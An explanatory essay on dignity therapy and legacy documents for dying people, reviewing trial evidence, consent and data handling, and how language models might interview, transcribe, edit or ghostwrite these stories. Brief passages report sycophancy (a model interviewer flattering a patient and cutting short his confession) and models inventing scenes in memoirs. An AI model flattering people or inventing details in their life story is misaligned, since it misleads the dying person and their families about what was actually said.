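# Fidelity, flattery and authorship when an AI model helps a dying person tell their life story

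## How life stories are recorded near the end of life, and what a model can do in the work

Life review is a guided conversation in which a person takes stock of their life. Hospices, palliative care teams and some families use it with people who are dying, and they often turn the conversation into a legacy document, an edited text of a few pages that the person leaves to people they choose. The best-known version in clinical use is dignity therapy, which the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov developed in the early 2000s. Asking the questions, typing up the recording and editing the text takes hours of skilled work. Over the past two years, researchers, clinics and small companies have begun to use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for parts of this work.

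### From life review to dignity therapy

In the 1950s, psychiatry and gerontology textbooks often treated an old person's reminiscing as a bad sign. Doctors took it for an early symptom of senile psychosis, roughly what is now called Alzheimer's disease, and thought people who did it were living in the past. In a 1963 paper, "The Life Review: An Interpretation of Reminiscence in the Aged", the American psychiatrist Robert Butler proposed that the rush of memory in late life is normal and has a purpose, because it brings back old events and unsettled conflicts for the person to reassess. This reassessment separates life review from plain reminiscence. A widower who tells how he met his wife is reminiscing, and he starts a life review if he goes on to ask whether he was a good husband.

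Butler's encyclopedia article *Life Review* describes people who reach acceptance or make peace with an estranged relative, but also people who believe they did something unforgivable and find the review very painful. In extreme cases the review ends in panic or suicide, and Butler thought the worst outcomes more likely when someone goes through it alone. He also warned that memoirs and spoken life reviews are not necessarily "the unvarnished truth", because they are attempts to make sense of a life in hindsight. Fidelity here therefore means that the document agrees with what the person said and meant. An editor usually has no way to find out whether it also agrees with what happened.

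Chochinov arrived at a similar practice from a different starting point. He and his colleagues interviewed terminally ill patients about what supported or damaged their sense of dignity, and built a model from the answers. In another study by the group, summarised by Grassi, Nanni and colleagues (2024) in *Dignity in Medicine*, 83.7% of patients with advanced cancer thought the feeling of not having made a meaningful or lasting contribution needed attention from health professionals. Of the concerns they list, only the fear of being a burden to others ranked higher, at 87.1%.

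Clinicians call the need behind that figure generativity, the wish to guide the people who come after and leave them something that lasts. This need explains why dignity therapy ends in a document, which clinical papers also call a generativity document, while Butler's life review could take place entirely in a person's thoughts. A dignity therapy document therefore has readers, some of whom appear in it.

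*Dignity Therapy* (Chochinov, Hack and colleagues, 2005) first reported the use of dignity therapy with terminally ill patients in Winnipeg and Perth, most of whom said they were satisfied with it. The therapy has since spread. *Use of dignity therapy in palliative care* (Velasco Yanez, Corpes and colleagues, 2025) gathered 82 studies and related documents from 2016 onward, 35 of them from 2023 or later. Most of the patient studies concerned cancer, but clinicians had also adapted the therapy for children, video calls and delivery by chaplains.

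The finished document is usually modest. The Alberta Cancer Foundation describes one by a rancher named Edge, who completed it shortly before he died of stomach cancer in November 2010. It is four pages long, written in the first person, and covers his father's riding, the ranch he bought with his wife Linda in 1976, and the rodeos they worked all week so they could attend. "I guess that's where I got the cowboy in me," he says of his father. That sentence would be easy to polish, but doing so would make it much worse, because a document like this is supposed to keep the person's voice as well as the facts.

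### The usual sequence

Chochinov's group went on to run a three-arm trial, first published in 2011 and reprinted as *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2013). Its timetable is a fair guide to how the therapy normally runs:

1. Introduction, about 30 minutes. The facilitator, meaning the trained person who conducts the interview and supervises the editing, explains the therapy, shows the patient the questions and asks them to think about what they might want to say.
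2. Interview, about 60 minutes, within a few days if possible. The facilitator records it and uses the questions as a framework, which the patient is free to leave.
3. Transcription. Someone types out the recording word for word.
4. Editing. An editor turns the transcript into a readable narrative. This usually means taking out colloquialisms, putting events into time order and removing remarks that the patient did not intend for the family.
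5. Read-back, about 30 minutes, within about four working days of the interview. The facilitator reads the whole draft aloud, and the patient corrects anything wrong or missing.
6. Handover. The patient receives the final version and passes it to a recipient, a person they have chosen to have it.

Altogether this asks a very ill person for three or four meetings over seven to ten days. It asks a lot of the staff too. In the trial, psychologists, psychiatrists and experienced palliative care nurses did the work after a three-day workshop, and the principal investigator read about one in six of the transcripts. (The trial found no significant effect on measured distress, though patients rated the therapy as more helpful than the two alternatives.)

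The steps depend on one another more than the list suggests. Fitchett, Emanuel and colleagues (2015), in *Care of the human spirit and the role of dignity therapy*, point out that patients can speak loosely in the interview because they know someone will edit the transcript before anyone else sees it. If the editing is careless, the family may read a remark that the patient made only because they expected it to be removed.

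The timetable also explains why software is appealing. Four working days is quick for typing up and editing an hour of speech by hand, but someone with two weeks left to live may be too ill for the read-back by the time the draft arrives.

### Three aims in one document

Fitchett and colleagues say the editing should produce a document that the patient finds pleasing to read, that is accurate, and that is "not damaging to anyone". More broadly, the work aims to record the life faithfully, comfort the speaker and be tactful toward the readers. For much of a life these aims are compatible, as in Edge's account of his father and his horse. They conflict when the person regrets something, particularly something they did to one of the recipients.

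An invented case shows how. Arthur does not exist. He is 74, a retired bus mechanic with weeks to live, and when the facilitator asks about his family he says:

> "I wasn't much of a father. I drank till Susan was twelve, thirteen. Her mother kept it all going. I did teach her to drive, mind, in the depot yard, in the old Bedford."

Susan is his daughter. Bedford was a British make of vans, lorries and buses, and "mind" is a spoken tag that means something like "though".

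A faithful record keeps Arthur's drinking, how long it lasted, and the credit he gives to Susan's mother. Arguably it also keeps his order, since he judges himself first and mentions the driving lessons last, as a small claim in his own favour. Opening with the lessons would change what he is saying, even if the facts stayed the same.

Softening the draft to comfort Arthur would mean guessing at what comforts him. Most listeners would want to tell him that he is being hard on himself, and a gentler draft might be easier for him to hear at the read-back. But perhaps he has waited forty years to say the second sentence aloud, and would be relieved to have somebody write it down.

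Tact is no simpler, because Susan lived in that house. She may have children who know nothing about the drinking, and giving her a printed page that they will one day find is a serious matter. Or she may remember all of it, and a document in which her father appears to have forgotten would hurt her more than the plain words. So it is hasty to treat fidelity as the harsh aim and the other two as the soft ones.

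Suppose an editor writes, "I wasn't always the father I wanted to be, but I taught Susan to drive." The sentence reads well, and Arthur might approve it. But the editor has left out his drinking and Susan's mother, and has added a wish to have been a better father, which Arthur may well have felt but did not express. In the standard procedure, Arthur settles such questions himself at the read-back, but by then the draft already contains somebody else's choices, and he can only object to the ones he notices.

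### Four jobs for a model

A model can do at least four jobs in recording a life story: interviewing, transcribing, editing and ghostwriting. Each job can go wrong in different ways and leaves different material to check the result against. What material is left probably matters more than how often each job goes wrong.

A model can act as the interviewer, asking questions and responding to the answers. *GuideLLM* (2025) does this for autobiography, following the Life Story Interview, a research protocol by the psychologist Dan McAdams that begins by asking people to imagine their life as a book and name its chapters. In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) built a voice companion that draws out older people's memories. They designed it with 11 older adults and tried it with 20 more, who found it enjoyable and easy to use. Neither project was aimed at dying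 people. ED GOAL-AI comes closer, talking by voice with emergency department patients about what matters to them in serious illness. It runs on local hardware because the conversations are so sensitive, and it is instructed not to make any statement about prognosis, diagnosis or treatment (*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, 2026).

An interviewer's mistakes get into the recording itself. Suppose the model answers Arthur's first sentence with "I'm sure you were a wonderful father." He may politely agree or change the subject, and never mention the drinking. Even if every later step is perfect, the record will still lack what he was about to say. Language models have a known tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or useful, which researchers call sycophancy. An interviewer can also add things to the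 story. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) cites laboratory work in which conversational models amplified false memories in witness interviews.

Transcription is the narrowest job and the easiest to check, because the recording survives and anyone can compare it with the text. Rahman and colleagues note earlier findings that variation in loudness, voice quality and pausing raises the error rate of speech recognition for older adults. A dying person is likely to be harder to follow than the volunteers in such studies. Even a small error can change the meaning. If the software drops one "the" from Arthur's last phrase, the transcript has him teaching Susan to drive "in old Bedford", which is a town. A stranger proofreading the text would miss the error because the sentence still makes sense.

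An editor works from a real transcript and cuts, reorders and smooths it. The typical fault is omission, though every sentence that remains may be true to the recording. Bains, Rapuri and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Enabled Editing of Patient Audio Interviews*, found that GPT-4o often cut details about who the patient was, as did novice human editors. Comparing the draft with the transcript will catch these omissions, but reading the draft alone will not, because it doesn't show what was cut. This is a problem for a procedure whose main safeguard is reading the draft to a tired patient.

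In some programmes, the questions come from a person or a fixed script rather than an AI model. In *A legacy visit your volunteers can run*, the small company Porchlight offers hospices software that reads questions aloud from a set library on a volunteer's or the family's tablet. Its AI only transcribes the speech and tidies the text. In a Mayo Clinic pilot of an AI-assisted legacy programme, a trained facilitator leads the conversation.

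As a ghostwriter, the model composes new prose from a few facts or a general request. People already use chatbots this way. Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026) describes Donna Guthrie, who had recently turned 80 and lost her brother when she asked ChatGPT to write her own obituary. She could correct the draft herself. The danger is invented detail, meaning anything in the text that the speaker did not say and that does not follow from what they said.

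Renze measured how far that can go. In 2025 she had OpenAI's models draft a first-person book of 366 daily entries, each built around a memory from her life. The models received a template, two sample days and a quotation for each entry, but not her records. An AI auditor then checked every entry against her memoirs, talks and other writing, and could not confirm the scene in 354 of them. Of those, 227 put real people, employers or places into made-up scenes, and 19 contradicted the record. This is one person's book, and an unconfirmed scene may still be true, since many real events are never written down. The models also had very little to work from, but when she repeated the exercise and gave the model excerpts from her records, 83.3% of the entries still failed the check.

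A ghostwriter who has only the notes "bus mechanic, daughter Susan, taught her to drive" about Arthur might well invent a stalled engine and rain on the windscreen. There is no recording to check these details against. Arthur could say whether it rained, if he remembers, but after he dies only Susan could.

In practice the jobs overlap. In *StorySage*, Talaei, Hippler and colleagues (2025) divided autobiography among five software components, including an interviewer, a scribe that takes notes and a writer that drafts the chapters. When they showed an early prototype to 20 adults, people found invented content in their autobiographies and missed their own voice, even though they had answered the questions themselves. A model that has to make a full chapter out of a thin interview will tend to fill the gaps, even if nobody has decided that it should ghostwrite. A request to make Arthur's four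 sentences "flow" could be enough. The practical way to tell which job a model has done is to try to trace each sentence of the draft to a passage in the recording.

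## Whether to offer it: what trials with human interviewers found

Making a legacy document takes hours of staff time and some of the patient's last good days. Patients who finish dignity therapy nearly always say it was worth doing, but the evidence that it reduces their distress is much weaker. Velasco Yanez and colleagues classed 24 of the 82 documents they collected on the therapy as randomised trials, but small samples were the most common weakness across all 82.

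### High ratings, unchanged distress

In a 2005 study, Chochinov and colleagues gave the therapy to 100 terminally ill patients. Afterwards, 91% said they were satisfied, 76% reported a heightened sense of dignity, 81% thought it had helped or would help their family, and 47% reported a stronger will to live. Scores for suffering and depression also improved slightly. But every patient received the therapy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from telling the life story rather than from better pain control or an hour of someone's undivided attention.

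The team's next trial, *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience*, had comparison groups. The researchers randomly assigned 441 patients in Winnipeg, Perth and New York, all with a life expectancy of six months or less, to dignity therapy (165), standard palliative care (140) or client-centred care (136). In client-centred care, a research nurse met the patient as often as a dignity therapist would have, and for about as long. The nurse kept the conversation to the illness and its symptoms, did not pursue questions of meaning, and produced no document. This group's results show what effect company and attention have without a life story.

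The researchers measured distress before and after with several standard questionnaires. One was the Patient Dignity Inventory, on which patients rate 25 possible problems, such as feeling a burden or being unable to think clearly, from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem). Others covered anxiety, depression, desire for death, spiritual wellbeing and quality of life. Among the 326 patients who completed the study, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

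The groups did differ in a survey at the end, in which patients rated statements about their part of the study from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement (shortened) | Dignity therapy | Standard care | Client-centred care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was helpful to me | 4.23 | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| Has helped or will help my family | 3.93 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| Has changed or could change how my family sees me | 3.58 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
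| Improved my quality of life | 3.54 | 2.96 | 2.84 |
| Increased my sense of dignity | 3.52 | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| Gave me more control over my life | 3.02 | 3.16 | 2.81 |
| Lessened my suffering | 2.86 | 2.70 | 2.77 |

On the first five statements, dignity therapy did better than both alternatives at p < 0.01, a strict threshold the researchers had set in advance because they were making many comparisons.

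### The floor effect and its limits

The researchers blame a floor effect for the flat distress scores. This happens when people already score so close to the best end of a scale that it has little room to show improvement. The trial did not require a minimum level of distress, and most of the patients who joined were not very distressed. At the start, none of the 25 problems on the Patient Dignity Inventory averaged as high as 3 (the score for "a problem") in any group. The feeling of not having made a meaningful contribution, which the therapy seems especially suited to treat, averaged 1.33 among the patients about to receive it. If the therapy had removed that feeling in every one of them, the average would have fallen by only a third of a point, to the minimum of 1.

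The defence is sound for items like that one, but some of the other scales left plenty of room for improvement. Patients in the dignity therapy group rated their quality of life at 6.48 out of 10 before the therapy and 6.39 after it. Their spiritual wellbeing score went from 34.7 to 34.0 out of 48. The researchers calculated that the trial had at least a 72% chance of detecting the smallest effect they were looking for, so it was not far too small.

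So patients leaned towards agreeing that the therapy had improved their quality of life, but their scores for quality of life had barely changed. One explanation is gratitude. They knew which treatment they had received, and they answered the survey at the end of the session in which somebody had read their life story aloud to them, when it would have been hard to give a low rating. However, staff whom the patients had never met collected the answers, which takes away some of the pressure to be polite. The comparison with standard care is also lopsided, because those patients were rating their part in a study that had given them only their usual care and a set of questionnaires.

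Gratitude alone, though, would probably have raised every rating. The last two rows of the table show that patients hardly credited dignity therapy with lessening their suffering, and rated it slightly below standard care for control over their lives. Patients in the client-centred group were almost as satisfied overall as those who received dignity therapy (4.17 against 4.26), but they were much less inclined to think that their family would benefit. This is roughly what one would expect if they had enjoyed the nurse's company but had nothing to hand on. The survey is therefore decent evidence that patients valued making something for their families, but poor evidence that they felt better afterwards.

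The survey's ratings also come only from patients who finished. Of the patients assigned to dignity therapy, 35% did not finish, nearly all because they died or became too ill, compared with 21% in each of the other two groups. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. They know of no one who left the therapy because it was upsetting, but it did ask more of patients than standard care did.

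*Dignity Therapy Led by Nurses or Chaplains* (Kittelson, 2019) tabulates other early studies that show the same split between ratings and distress scores. Among 45 British patients with advanced cancer, those who had the therapy scored no better on the Patient Dignity Inventory, though they were more hopeful a week later. A trial with 64 older residents of British care homes found no difference on its main measures, but the treated residents were more likely to feel that the therapy had made life more meaningful. In a Danish study of 80 patients, which had no control group, quality of life fell over the course of the therapy, but the patients still answered the feedback questionnaire favourably.

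### What the document adds

*Dignity Therapy and Life Review for Palliative Care Patients* (2017) describes an attempt to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the document, which a trial comparing dignity therapy with usual care cannot do. The researchers randomly assigned 70 people with advanced terminal disease to dignity therapy, life review or a waiting list. The life review followed the same protocol as dignity therapy, except that nobody made a document from it. Fifty-six people completed the study.

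Scores for generativity and ego-integrity (a settled acceptance of one's life as a whole) rose in the dignity therapy group but not in the other two. Dignity-related distress and physical, social and emotional wellbeing did not change significantly in any group. The researchers conclude that making the legacy document raised the scores.

When the patients on the researchers' own waiting list later had dignity therapy, including the document, their scores did not change significantly, which gives some reason for doubt. But these patients had grown sicker while they waited, and there were only about two dozen of them at the start, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. The original rise may also have been due to chance. The document probably does contribute something, since the finding fits what patients in the 2011 trial said about their families, but a sample of 56 people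 is too small to rely on heavily.

Patients were also highly satisfied with life review, so someone who would like to talk but is uneasy about leaving anything in writing can reasonably just have the conversation.

### The largest trial and its scale

The best-known positive result comes from *Engaging Mortality* (Wilkie, Fitchett and colleagues, 2024), a US study that analysed 579 cancer outpatients aged 55 or over at six centres. It was the largest study of dignity therapy to that date, according to the University of Florida College of Nursing's *UF-led Study Shows Dignity Therapy Comforts Whether Guided by Nurse or Chaplain* (2024).

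The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which whole clinics switch from usual care to a new treatment at randomly assigned times. All six clinics began with usual care. After about a year, two added dignity therapy, led by chaplains at one and by nurses at the other. Another pair followed a year later, and then the last pair. Researchers can compare each clinic with itself before the change, and use the clinics still waiting to estimate what would have happened over time anyway. Wilkie and colleagues chose this design because they thought chaplains and nurses who had just trained in the therapy would find it difficult to withhold it from half of their patients.

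The trial's main outcome was the score on the Dignity Impact Scale, which has seven statements, each rated from 1 to 5, for a total between 7 and 35. One statement, according to Kittelson, is that the past month's care has strengthened the patient's sense of dignity. After adjustment for starting score, clinic and period, patients scored 1.7 points higher with chaplain-led therapy than with usual care, and 2.1 points higher with nurse-led therapy. The difference between chaplains and nurses was not significant.

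The result depends heavily on that adjustment, because the groups started with different scores. The dignity therapy group rose from 24.3 to 26.2, a gain of 1.9 points, while the usual care group rose from 25.9 to 26.3, a gain of 0.4. The treated patients caught up, but some catching up can happen without treatment, since people who score low on one occasion often score nearer the average on the next. The published estimates are larger than the 1.5-point difference between these gains because the statistical model also corrects for differences between clinics and periods. Those corrections are reasonable, and the result held up when the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, race, education and income. But the last period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when every clinic had already switched to dignity therapy and no usual care group remained for comparison.

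The choice of scale matters more. Kittelson explains in the trial's protocol that the seven statements come from the feedback questionnaire patients fill in after dignity therapy, and that the therapy had already done well on them in 2011. When the team rescored the 2011 data on the new scale, dignity therapy averaged 21.4 points, standard care 17.7 and client-centred care 17.9. The American trial therefore confirmed, this time with a measurement before as well as after, that patients think the therapy helped their dignity. The effect was smaller, at 0.4 of a standard deviation against 0.7 in the rescored data. The trial did not overturn the earlier finding on distress.

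Kittelson gives a fair reason for changing the outcome, suggesting that talking about one's life may not affect pain or nausea, in which case earlier researchers measured the wrong things. But Wilkie and colleagues also measured outcomes that ought to suit the therapy, including preparation for death, peaceful awareness of the prognosis and a sense of life completion. Overall, the therapy made no significant difference to these outcomes. The questions on life completion ask, among other things, whether patients have been able to share important things with their family, which is where one would most expect a legacy document to help.

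### Trials with distressed patients

If a floor effect hid a real benefit in 2011, trials with more distressed patients should find it. Seiler, Amann and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, point to a Portuguese trial by Julião and colleagues whose patients were far more distressed at the start. They averaged 10.0 for anxiety and 14.0 for depression on the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, where a score above 7 on either half suggests a problem, compared with 5.2 and 5.9 in the 2011 trial. Kittelson reports that, among 60 patients in Portugal, those who had dignity therapy were less anxious and depressed than the controls after four and fifteen days, but not after thirty.

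Seiler and colleagues ran a trial in Zurich that admitted only patients with a combined score of at least 8. They assigned 68 patients to dignity therapy, dignity therapy that a family caregiver could join, or standard care, and later merged the two therapy groups because so few patients were left. Among the 28 treated patients with follow-up data, average distress was 17.0 both before the therapy and a week after it. Among 14 patients in standard care, it rose from 13.6 to 17.8. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the therapy protects people from getting worse.

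Dignity therapy may protect dying patients from getting worse, which can be a real gain even if they don't improve. Iani, De Vincenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Dignity Therapy Helps Terminally Ill Patients Maintain a Sense of Peace*, found that hospice patients in Rome who received the therapy kept a roughly steady sense of peace, scoring 9.1 before it and 8.9 at the last follow-up. Scores fell from 8.5 to 5.0 among patients who didn't receive it. But the groups were tiny, and peace was the only one of eight outcomes that clearly followed this pattern. In Zurich, the controls began less distressed than the treated patients and ended at about the same level, which could reflect protection or chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed 42 patients in each group.

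Pooling the trials leaves open whether to offer dignity therapy. Zheng, Guo and colleagues combined nine trials with 871 patients in their meta-analysis, *Dignity therapy, psycho-spiritual well-being and quality of life in the terminally ill* (2021, in print 2023), and found no significant effect on dignity, hope, spiritual wellbeing or quality of life. They did find that anxiety and depression each fell by more than a standard deviation, so they recommend the therapy for both.

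That is a surprisingly large effect for three or four meetings. It came from five trials whose results varied widely, and it disappeared when Zheng and colleagues left out three of them, the Portuguese trial and two from China. One of the remaining two was the 2011 trial, whose patients had little anxiety to begin with, so the disagreement could mean that the therapy helps people who are distressed and has no measurable effect on those who are not. It could also mean that the trials with the big effects were weaker. The Chinese researchers reported little about how they had guarded against bias, and in all nine trials it was impossible to hide from patients which treatment they were getting. The Zurich result, which came too late for the pooled analysis, counts somewhat against the idea that the therapy works for distressed patients.

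Anxious patients have alternatives to dignity therapy, such as counselling. *Impact of Spiritual Support Interventions on the Quality of Life*, a review, describes a small comparison of the two. Patients in both groups became less distressed, but counselling reduced anxiety more.

*Effect of dignity therapy on meaning in life scores of cancer patients*, a 2025 Brazilian before-and-after study of 30 hospital patients, reports improvements that were not statistically significant. A 2026 review, *Exploring the use of narrative-based approaches in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, found three studies of dignity therapy in people with that disease, which causes progressive loss of muscle control. One found a significant change on the Patient Dignity Inventory and the other two did not. Velasco Yanez and Laranjeira have published a plan for a randomised trial with 96 cancer inpatients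 in Brazil. Its main outcome is the Dignity Impact Scale, so a good result would again show mostly that patients feel the therapy served their dignity.

### Who can take part, and when to ask

Most of the people considered for these trials never told their story. In the 2011 trial, the team assessed 1,513 patients and found 42% ineligible, mainly because they were too ill. Half of the rest agreed to join and about three quarters of those finished, or roughly one in five of everyone assessed. In Rome, Iani and colleagues assessed 951 hospice patients and ended with 35. Only four declined for lack of interest, while 883 did not meet the entry criteria, which ruled out people with dementia, severe fatigue or less than a month to live. Of the 64 who entered, 11 died before the first questionnaire. In Zurich, the researchers started with 771 patients and ended with 42.

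Some of this is due to the consent forms and repeated questionnaires that research requires, and fewer people would drop out if a hospice simply offered the therapy. Even so, the results come from patients who were clear-headed and had some strength left. The trials generally excluded people who had delirium or significant cognitive impairment, or who did not speak the study's language. The 2011 team advises against offering dignity therapy to anyone who is delirious or cognitively impaired, partly because a few families were unhappy with documents from patients who had become too ill to answer properly.

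The American trial was skewed even more towards healthier patients. To take part, patients had to be well enough to have about two months to live on average, and most were much fitter than that. When asked about their health, 39% described themselves as relatively healthy and only 26% as terminally ill. The strongest positive result in the field therefore comes largely from people who did not consider themselves terminally ill.

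That may be an argument for asking earlier. Palachi, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of early dignity therapy on quality of life*, gave the therapy to 39 people with incurable brain tumours, 18 of whom had a prognosis of more than a year. A week later, death anxiety in this group of 18 had fallen by 6.5 points on a 75-point scale, and dignity-related distress had fallen too. Patients with less than a year to live gained less, and their physical and functional wellbeing declined over the following month. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the therapy's effects from the course of the disease. But all 18 of the healthier patients completed the therapy, compared with 90% of the sicker group, which shows that people will do it early. Starting early also leaves time to correct the draft.

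Seiler and colleagues likewise concluded that the offer should come sooner, and they doubted that a busy ward could provide the therapy at all. Each patient needed one and a half to three hours of a therapist's time, plus three to five hours of transcription and editing. They suggested giving the list of questions to families, who can ask them and record the answers however they like. Software that sped up transcription and editing would reduce the larger share of the time required. But trained people did the interviewing in all of these trials, and they may be a large part of why patients thought well of the therapy.

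Zheng and colleagues found no reports of side effects in their nine trials, which is somewhat reassuring given that Butler feared panic and suicide. But Butler worried most about people who review their lives alone, and the patients in these trials had a professional to talk to, face to face or, in one trial, by videophone.

A facilitator can therefore tell Arthur, the invented bus mechanic, that most people who do this are glad they did, and that many feel they have given their family something. The facilitator should not promise him that it will lift his mood. If he is depressed or frightened, he needs help with that whether or not he records anything. He has only weeks to live, so the facilitator should ask him now and make it easy for him to say no.

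## Consent, recipients and family readers

If Arthur says yes, he and the facilitator need to agree before the first question on who will read the result, what the software will do, where the recording will go and what should happen if he dies halfway through. These details are dull to discuss when he has only weeks to live, but if he doesn't decide them, once he dies other people will have to guess what he wanted, and some of them will have a stake in the answer.

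### Whether he can agree, and on which day

Patients don't always feel free to refuse. In *Feasibility, acceptability and adaption of dignity therapy*, Mai, Goebel and colleagues (2018) asked staff on two German palliative care units about the therapy. A chaplain said some patients feared worse treatment if they declined requests such as taking part in students' teaching. So it helps if the person who makes the offer doesn't also control the pain relief. It also helps to give patients time to decide. In *Assessing the feasibility, acceptability and potential effectiveness of Dignity Therapy*, Hall, Edmonds and colleagues (2009) describe a procedure for hospital patients in London in which a research assistant hands over a letter and comes back at least 24 hours later. A day is a lot to ask of someone in Arthur's position, but he can have a few hours to decide without anyone waiting by the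 bed.

He also needs to know roughly how ill he is. Houmann, Rydahl-Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the feasibility of the Dignity Therapy interview*, tried to introduce the therapy at a Danish clinic for gynaecological cancer. Of the 29 patients they invited, 17 refused, ten never replied and two took part. Staff often left patients out because they doubted these patients had realised their disease was incurable. One patient asked whether she was "this far out now" that she should be writing her life testimony.

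The Danish team recommends gentler wording for patients who do not talk openly about death. For instance, the therapist can ask about the important things in their life rather than what they want people to remember. This is kind, but someone who thinks he is jotting down a few memories has not agreed to leave his last words. The questions can be as gentle as he likes, as long as someone has told him that his family may read his answers after he dies.

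Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Arthur might be able to decide to talk about the bus depot but unable to weigh up whether to let a company keep recordings of his voice. The time matters because delirium, a sudden confusion common in the last weeks of life, comes and goes over hours, so he could be lucid in the morning and too confused to decide by the afternoon.

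In the London procedure, patients take the Blessed Orientation Memory Concentration Test after giving written consent. It has six short tasks, such as naming the month and counting backwards from 20, and a patient who gets everything wrong scores 28. On Chochinov's advice, the team excludes anyone who scores 15 or more, and the research assistant stays to chat about neutral topics so that the person does not feel dismissed. Only two people failed this test in *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience*, the 2011 trial, because staff had already ruled out most confused patients. In Germany, cognitive impairment ruled out 74 of the 410 people admitted to the two units.

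The test is quick, but it measures orientation and memory. A patient could pass it without knowing who will read the document, or get the month wrong and still know exactly what he wants to say to his daughter. Asking Arthur to explain the plan in his own words better shows whether he understands it.

Whether he can give an account that represents him is a separate question. Hall and colleagues exclude people with moderate or severe impairment, partly because their documents would probably reflect a "fractured sense of self", which could distress both them and their readers. Milder impairment need not exclude anyone. *Improving Dignity of Care in Community-Dwelling Elderly Patients with Cognitive Decline* (Ounalli, Mamo and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of seven people with early dementia. Their relatives sat in and often prompted them or confirmed events. The work took longer than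 usual, but the participants could still convey what had mattered in their lives.

For Arthur, this means a brief check when he consents, when the recording starts and when he approves the text, each at the time of day when he is usually clearest. If a program asks the questions, a person should still look in on him, because a fluent story told in delirium can pass for a memory in a transcript.

### Who will read it, and when

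Hall and colleagues ask patients at the start who they want to leave the document to, so the therapist can guide them towards what those people would want to know. Patients can change their minds at any time. The finished document is their property, and they can have as many copies as they like, destroy it, or leave it among their papers with the will.

If Arthur decides at the start that Susan will read his story, he may leave out the drinking. But if he names nobody, he may say things believing they will stay private, and then feel under pressure to hand them over. It seems fairer to ask him first who will read it and remind him that he can cut anything later.

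Some patients have nobody to name as a recipient. One of Houmann's patients lived alone with his mother and could not think of anyone he wanted to make a document for, not even her. Houmann's Danish team concluded that therapists should clarify the recipients before starting, to avoid hurting people who have none. Hall and colleagues let such patients take part anyway, which seems the better rule, since this man still enjoyed the therapist's visits. The facilitator can ask "Is this for anyone in particular?", which is easier for someone with no recipient to answer than "Who are your loved ones?"

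When the document is handed over deserves as much thought as who receives it. Of the 30 German documents, 19 went to the patient alone, to hand over in person or leave for after death. Three went to the patient and relatives together, and eight went straight to relatives. If Arthur gives Susan the document while he is alive, she can tell him that she forgives him, that he has the dates wrong, or that her mother's part was bigger than he thinks. He may want that more than anything, or he may be unable to face it. If she receives it after the funeral, both are spared that conversation, but they also lose the chance to talk about what he wrote.

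Someone also has to keep track of instructions that take effect at death, and occasionally the instructions need revising. In *Dignity Therapy in Pediatrics*, Schuelke and Rubenstein (2020) describe working with Shahd Shahroor, a 17-year-old girl in Houston who had cystic fibrosis and expected to die soon. She wanted her story to go to Palestine after her death, and the hospital had it translated into Arabic. She then received a lung transplant, and at 20 she was living at home with her family.

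Nobody asks the recipient's permission, as several of the Danish patients noticed. Five objected when the therapist invited them to leave "instructions" for their families, because they felt this would violate their readers' free will, and two thought even words of guidance were inappropriate. The team dropped "instructions" from the Danish questions. Susan might not want a letter from her father, Arthur. The facilitator can't call her to ask unless Arthur agrees, but he can put the pages in a sealed envelope labelled with what is inside. She can then open it when she likes or never.

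### What the software does, and where the words go

Consent to "AI" in general means very little. Arthur needs to know which jobs a model will do, in a sentence he could repeat to Susan. "I'll ask the questions, a program will type up the recording and suggest cuts, and I'll check them" is enough. If a program is going to ask the questions, he must know before it starts, because he might otherwise tell it something believing that a person was listening. He should also know whether refusing the software would mean a longer wait while the hospice does the work by hand, or no document at all.

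Susan has an interest in this too. A line on the last page could tell her that a program helped to edit the text and that her father heard all of it. She might then wonder about a few sentences, but she would probably wonder about all of them if she found out some other way.

The recording usually exists in more places than the patient imagines. Schuelke and Rubenstein began with a large professional microphone but ended up using their own mobile phones and the hospital's secure transcription service. The phones were less cumbersome and felt more natural to the people they interviewed. But the audio may then be stored on a phone, on a transcription company's server and in a backup, and if a language model edits the text, the company that runs the model may also hold a copy. The facilitator should be able to list these places and say when each copy will be deleted. Using software that runs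 on the hospice's own machines reduces the number of places.

It is hard to decide how long to keep the recording, because fidelity and tact conflict. The recording is the only evidence of what Arthur said, so anyone who later doubts the document will need it, but it also contains everything he asked the editor to take out. Some families will treasure the voice more than the pages, while others would rather not have the twenty minutes on the divorce. The hospice has to keep the recording until the text is final. After that, Arthur can decide whether to leave it to someone or have it erased.

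Using the material to train a model needs separate permission. A model can edit a transcript without being trained on it. Training changes the model itself, and deleting the file afterwards does not reverse the change. Models have also sometimes reproduced passages of their training text word for word. Training on more weak and breathless voices might improve speech recognition, which handles them badly, and some patients would be glad to help. But Arthur can't easily judge what he is giving away, and the story is partly about Susan, so the default should be not to allow training.

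In the Houston programme, Schuelke and Rubenstein asked each family for separate permission to share the story with the care team, with other patients, at academic meetings or in journals, and they asked again before submitting their paper. Of eight patients or families who had completed documents, four agreed to publication. Families who declined had been grateful for the document but felt that the story was "too personal" for others to read. Agreeing to make a document therefore does not imply agreeing to any further use of it.

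Written limits matter more for Arthur than for a healthy customer, because he may die within a month of the interview and his data protection rights will end then. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union covers only living people, though some EU countries have added rules for the dead.

### Posthumous chatbots

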